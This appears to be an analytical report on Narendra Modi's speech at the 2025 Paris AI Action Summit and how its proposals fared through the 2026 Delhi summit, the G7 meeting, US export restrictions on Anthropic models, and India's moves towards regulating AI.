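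The balance of risk and benefit depends on what the model can do. Releasing the weights of a system that translates farming advice into Marathi carries little danger and has an obvious benefit. But if a model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, a single release might be irreversible, and the Seoul promise not to deploy a system with unmanageable risks would be much harder to keep. Outside scrutiny also does not require open weights, since the third-party evaluators that Anthropic wanted could test a closed model if its developer or a government gave them access.

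The two camps in Paris were not clearly split over open-source AI. According to *AI Action Summit report*, from the United Nations platform AI for Good, Bengio's safety report examines open weights at length and acknowledges the importance of open source. Political enthusiasm for openness had more to do with access than safety. The Atlantic Council observed that Europe, India and others in the Global South were pinning their hopes of an AI boom on open-source development. In *India Will Host the Next Global AI Summit*, an article for Tech Policy Press, Sinha (2025) wrote that the Paris summit was significant because of its emphasis on open source, and urged India to build on it.

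### Vance's compliment

The most prominent response to the speech came from Vance, who spoke after Modi in the same session. He said he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. On jobs, he said, "I appreciate Prime Minister Modi's point." He added that AI would make people more productive and "will never replace human beings", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025).

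Modi said that technology changes work without making it disappear, which is a weaker claim than Vance's that AI would not replace people. Modi's claim is compatible with AI replacing many people in their present jobs. If software took over all bookkeeping and every former bookkeeper found other work, Modi would still be right, but Vance's claim would be hard to defend. Modi's request for retraining makes sense only if some people will have to change jobs.

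Indian media then attributed Vance's version to Modi. LatestLY's *JD Vance Supports PM Modi's View That AI Won't Replace Humans* said Modi believed that AI "can never replace humans". NDTV's *I Appreciate His Point* quoted Modi's words on jobs, but still described Vance as agreeing with him about whether AI can replace people. People who know the speech only from these reports will think Modi made a much bolder prediction than he did.

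Christy Hoffman, general secretary of the trade union body UNI Global Union, had drawn a less optimistic lesson from history the day before Modi's speech. According to Axios, she planned to tell the summit that an inclusive transition to AI was "possible but far from guaranteed", and that even modest projections had many millions of workers losing their jobs within five years.

Vance and Modi were further apart on governance. Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, and wanted international rules that encourage the technology instead of strangling it. Modi also wanted governance to promote innovation, but he began with the need for collective standards that address risks. Vance made the headlines. In *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’*, written for the Associated Press, Adamson and Madhani (2025) framed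 the session around that comparison and his promise to cut red tape.

### Critics and admirers of the speech

Sinha, one of the few critics who wrote directly about Modi's speech, called it "extremely generic" and "mundane". This is fair for most of the opening address, especially the sentences beginning "we must", but less so for the idea that access is part of governance, which Sinha picked out as a clue to how India might run the next summit.

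Sinha's more serious argument was that a summit series about innovation, investment and access instead of safety suits the Indian government, which can host a summit without inviting scrutiny of its own rules. India regulates AI lightly, even in healthcare and facial recognition, where mistakes and misuse can do great harm. The speech is consistent with this argument, since Modi boasted of India's technical and legal solutions for data privacy and did not mention any weakness in its protections. But the argument shows only that India benefits from the shift, not that it caused it. France had changed the agenda before India was announced as co-chair. Sinha still saw some value in a summit in India, which could draw attention to how badly language technology serves many of the languages spoken in Asia.

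Indian commentary was often warmer. *PM Modi at AI Summit 2025*, published by MP-IDSA, a defence think tank in New Delhi, said Modi's participation highlighted "India's emerging leadership in AI" and its commitment to responsible innovation. It praised the speech's range, from farming and health to energy, and treated the agreements India and France signed during the visit as part of the same success. Its evidence for this leadership was mostly India's presence and partnerships. It also credited Modi with saying India has the world's largest AI talent base, when he had claimed only one of the largest.

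Other reports also made Modi's wording slightly stronger. Aggarwal's *In Paris, Modi pitches for AI for all, Global South* presented the speech as a vision of AI as a "global public good". Modi spoke of "the global good" and, separately, of applications "for public good", but he never used the combined phrase, which suggests something that everyone is entitled to share. Business Standard reported him as saying that AI regulation should foster innovation as well as reduce risk, but he said "governance", which commits a government to much less than "regulation" does.

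Many people online saw a clip in which Macron appeared to refuse Modi's hand, but EBU Spotlight's *Video claiming to show Macron snubbing Modi is misleading* reports that livestream footage shows the two men shaking hands moments earlier.

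## What became of the speech's proposals?

India hosted the next summit, as Modi had offered. His other proposals led mostly to voluntary frameworks, although at home India built some of what he had promised. His emphasis also changed. Sixteen months after Paris he was asking for AI systems that are safe by design, and by October 2026 his technology minister wanted a law on AI.

### Hosting the next summit

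By June 2025 the Indian government was asking the public for views on the event, which it now called the AI Impact Summit. The key word in the summits' names had changed from "safety" to "action" and then to "impact". Singh and colleagues describe the new theme as a shift in focus from developing frontier models safely to using AI in farming, health, education and government.

The India AI Impact Summit ran in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026 and was open to the public. Twenty-two heads of state or government attended. Singh and colleagues put total attendance at about 600,000, while Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) gives 300,000. Neither explains how the figure was reached, but both are far above the 100 people Britain admitted to its summit at Bletchley.

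Companies announced more than $200 billion of AI investment, most of it from the Indian conglomerates Reliance and Adani, which plan to spend it over seven years or more. Thirteen developers, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and India's Sarvam AI, signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They promised to publish anonymised findings on how people use their systems, which should help governments follow AI's effects on jobs. They also promised to test those systems better in underrepresented languages and cultures, which comes closest to answering Modi's warning in Paris about bias. Neither promise deals with dangerous capabilities, which were the subject of the companies' promises in Seoul.

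Fortune (2026) called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". Brookings, whose researchers took part, described it as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". Chief executives had a roundtable with government leaders, but unions and human rights groups had no comparable platform. The organisers told Galgotias University to leave its stall after a representative presented a Chinese robot dog as the university's own work. They also closed the venue to the public on the day Modi spoke, although people had registered.

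### The Delhi declaration

The Delhi declaration came out late on 21 February, a day later than expected. Early reports gave 88 endorsers, which GDN Online broke down into 86 countries and two international organisations. The list later published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Singh and colleagues give 92 countries plus the two organisations, apparently counting the organisations twice.

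The United States and the United Kingdom, which had both refused to sign in Paris, endorsed the Delhi declaration, as did China and Russia. The wording probably made this easier, since "voluntary" appears ten times and the signatories merely "take note" of most of the initiatives they list. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI, but Brookings concluded that Washington might still accept voluntary cooperation. Britain's change of mind is harder to explain from the text. Britain had faulted the Paris statement on both security and global governance. The Delhi declaration has a short section on security, but it is no clearer than the Paris statement about global governance.

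Neither "safe" nor "safety" appears in the declaration. The relevant section is headed "Secure and Trusted AI", although the working group was called "Safe and Trusted AI". According to Singh and colleagues, that group proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared repository to help countries of the Global South test and evaluate AI systems. The declaration's signatories recognised a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared platform for tools, benchmarks and good practice. The descriptions are so similar that this is probably the same project with "Safety" removed from the name. If so, governments were avoiding the term more than the testing itself. A shared set of tests could be very useful to a country that buys its AI systems from abroad and can't afford a testing institute, but only if someone maintains the tests, which nobody is obliged to do.

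### Open source

In Paris, Modi spent one sentence on open source, linking it to trust and transparency. He gave reasons for supporting it in a speech in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, published by the Indian Prime Minister's Office. He said some countries and companies see AI as a "strategic asset" to develop in secret, while India thinks AI will benefit the world only when people share it. When code is open, he said, "millions of young minds" can make it "safer and better".

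The argument in Delhi that many people working on a system will repair its faults was new. In Paris, Modi had argued that people can trust what they can inspect. Ordinary open-source software gives the newer argument some support, since strangers do find and fix one another's bugs. The argument is weaker for trained models, because repairing one copy doesn't repair the copies other people have already downloaded.

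The declaration's signatories were more cautious than Modi. They said open-source applications could help AI spread "where appropriate", which leaves every government and company free to decide when that is.

Open models became useful to India a few months later for a reason that had little to do with safety. In June the United States cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) reported that Indian companies were increasingly looking at open-weight models that they could run on their own infrastructure. Its two examples, GLM-5.2 and Qwen, were both Chinese, so open models gave India an alternative to American suppliers but not yet one developed in India.

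### Access for the Global South

The main answer to Modi's call to pool resources was the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* describes it as a framework for expanding affordable access to basic AI resources. Singh and colleagues report that 25 countries and international organisations endorsed it, little more than a quarter of the number that backed the declaration. In the declaration, governments only took note of the Charter as "a voluntary and non-binding framework", so endorsing it did not oblige a government to share chips, data or models.

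A second, more modest and more practical initiative, the Global AI Impact Commons, is a library of AI projects that have already worked somewhere. It lists the money, staff and technology each project required, so that other countries can judge whether to copy it. One entry describes Adalat AI, a system used in Indian courtrooms. African courts, which share the common law tradition, are now trying it. This fits Modi's offer in Paris to share India's experience.

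Singh and colleagues think the library will need permanent funding and regular checking to stay reliable, and would like it to include projects that failed. Their praise deserves a little caution, since their institution, Carnegie India, helped create the library. But including failures is a good suggestion, because a health ministry choosing a diagnostic tool would learn at least as much from a project a hospital abandoned as from one its developers recommend.

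### India's own model and chips

Modi said in Paris that India was building its own large language model, and India kept that promise. At the Delhi summit, Sarvam AI launched two models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. BharatGen, a government-backed project, launched Param2, which has 17 billion parameters and supports 22 Indian languages.

These models reduce India's dependence on foreign ones more for some tasks than for others. A model that handles 22 Indian languages could be very useful in a government office or a clinic. But according to TechRepublic's *India's Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits* (2026), India still had few proven domestic alternatives for frontier cybersecurity, advanced coding or scientific work.

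The shared compute that Modi described in Paris has also grown. By February 2026 the government's pool held about 38,000 GPUs, the chips used for most AI computing, and the government planned to add more than 20,000. That would bring the total to roughly 58,000, some 40,000 short of the 100,000 that Singh and colleagues give as the target for the end of 2026. A larger pool makes compute cheaper for Indian researchers, but the chips still come mostly from foreign suppliers, so India does not control the supply.

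### GPAI and the two French bodies

In his closing remarks in Paris, Modi asked for the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) to include more of the Global South. The Delhi declaration neither repeats the request nor records any progress on it. It refers only to "existing international and other initiatives" and does not mention GPAI. Modi did not raise the matter in his February speech either. As host, India focused on new platforms that any country could join, which was easier than persuading GPAI's members to change an existing body.

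The official text of the closing remarks calls the two French initiatives the "AI Foundation" and the "Council for Sustainable AI", which are not their usual names. The first was almost certainly Current AI, a foundation launched in Paris with $400 million to fund public-interest AI. The second was probably the Coalition for Sustainable AI, which France set up with UN agencies to reduce AI's environmental damage. The coalition was still active in June 2025, when its website carried India's public consultation on the Delhi summit. The Delhi declaration doesn't mention the foundation or the coalition.

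The Delhi summit produced another set of voluntary principles on energy, the subject of the second initiative. Singh and colleagues expect the capacity of India's data centres to rise from about 1.5 gigawatts in 2025 to 9 gigawatts in 2030, and their share of national electricity use from under 1% to about 3%. They expect annual water use to more than double, to 358 billion litres. Most of the centres are in cities that are already short of water, and Indian law does not require a comprehensive environmental assessment for building one. India has also not yet made the green power and efficient models that Modi called for in Paris a condition for building data centres.

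### Governance and standards

Modi's February speech was, if anything, more cheerful about AI than his Paris address. He said that "India does not see fear in AI." He called global standards an urgent need, but the standards he described were labels and watermarks identifying AI-generated content. He compared them to nutrition labels on food. He also wanted AI to be safe for children.

He went further on 17 June 2026, as a guest at the G7 summit in Évian, France. The official text, the Embassy of India, Kathmandu's *English Translation of Prime Minister's statement during the G7 Summit* (2026), contains four suggestions. The first was to promote "safe-by-design AI systems", in which safety is a fundamental part of the design. The second was to develop common standards, testing frameworks and regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new products, often under relaxed rules. The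 press release from the Indian Prime Minister's Office (2026) has "regulatory guidelines" instead of sandboxes. He also asked for cooperation against deepfakes and fraud, and for AI's benefits to reach the Global South.

In Paris, Modi did not use the word "safety", and he asked for standards without describing any. In Évian he offered civil aviation and shipping as models. Aviation is a demanding comparison, because countries agree on standards through a UN agency and national regulators must certify an aircraft before it carries passengers. An equivalent rule for AI would prevent companies from releasing a frontier model until it had passed a test. Modi did not ask for that, or suggest who should write the standards. The harms he named were cyberattacks, fraud, deepfakes, misinformation and the exploitation of children. He did not mention weapons or AI systems escaping human control, although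 he praised the Pope's call for meaningful human control. His call for testing was a clear departure from Paris, although the session was about the "safe, rapid and efficient" rollout of AI, so any guest would have been expected to talk about safety.

### Did American restrictions prompt the request for access?

Modi also told the G7 that "democratic nations should have access" to frontier models that could help them protect critical infrastructure from cyberattack. Five days earlier, on 12 June, the US government had ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company responded by disabling both for everyone. According to the German broadcaster DW, Washington was concerned that users could bypass the models' safety rules with cleverly worded prompts.

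India's request predates the order. *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access* (Kumar, 2026) reported on 29 April that the government was already negotiating with Washington and Anthropic for access to an earlier version of Mythos, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Rediff's *Indian Firms Gain Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI For Cybersecurity* (2026) reported on 6 June that some Indian agencies and firms had obtained it. The timing still suggests that Modi was responding to the order, though he did not mention it. The order probably made the request more urgent, and it certainly gave him a sympathetic audience. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* reports that Macron pressed for wider access at the same summit, and describes a compromise under which "trusted partners" might receive the models.

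India raised the issue directly with Washington soon afterwards. Seth (2026), in *US assures India over AI 'kill switch' as 'Pax Silica' expands*, quoted S. Krishnan, the top official at India's IT ministry, as saying that the Americans had assured India that access, once provided, "will not be cut off". According to DW, Anthropic announced at the end of June that Washington had lifted the controls on both models. Gupta wrote days later that the restrictions on Mythos 5 remained, and that only the original members of Anthropic's cybersecurity programme could use it. The two accounts conflict on whether the controls still applied, but India was still asking for access in July. Meanwhile, the ministry tested critical software with other models, which Krishnan rated at 60–70% of Mythos's ability.

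In early November CERT-In, India's cybersecurity agency, gained access to Mythos, according to the Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*. The agency planned to begin slowly. India got part of what Modi had asked for, but through a decision about one agency rather than a rule that other democracies could rely on. His request was also narrower than his position in Paris, where he had wanted access "to all, especially in the Global South". Limiting access to democracies would exclude much of the Global South. That limit may be sensible for a model that can break into computer systems, but it implies that some AI is too dangerous to share with everyone, which is in tension with his February argument for open code.

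### Regulation in India and the Geneva summit

The Indian government moved towards regulation in the autumn of 2026. On 8 October Vaishnaw, the technology minister, promised a consultation paper within a month. Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) quotes him as calling safety "the most important point". EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reports him saying on 23 October that AI's risks now warranted a law, only months after the government had said it did not need one covering all sectors.

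His ministry sounded less sure about the form it should take. In a November report by the news agency PTI, which the Free Press Journal republished, ministry sources said that regulators in sectors such as telecoms should go ahead with their own rules. Those could be stricter where the risks were greater, whereas strict rules from the ministry would affect everyone. The consultation paper then missed its deadline. Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported on 6 December that the ministry blamed recent advances in AI. Fast progress is a fair reason to revise a paper, but the ministry could give the same reason for a delay next year.

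The next summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications gives it two priorities: using AI for prosperity and progress for all, and encouraging "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The word "safe", which was missing from the Delhi declaration, thus returns alongside the aims that India and France had put in its place. Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, is in charge of the preparations. La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) puts the expected cost at about six million Swiss francs. The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028.
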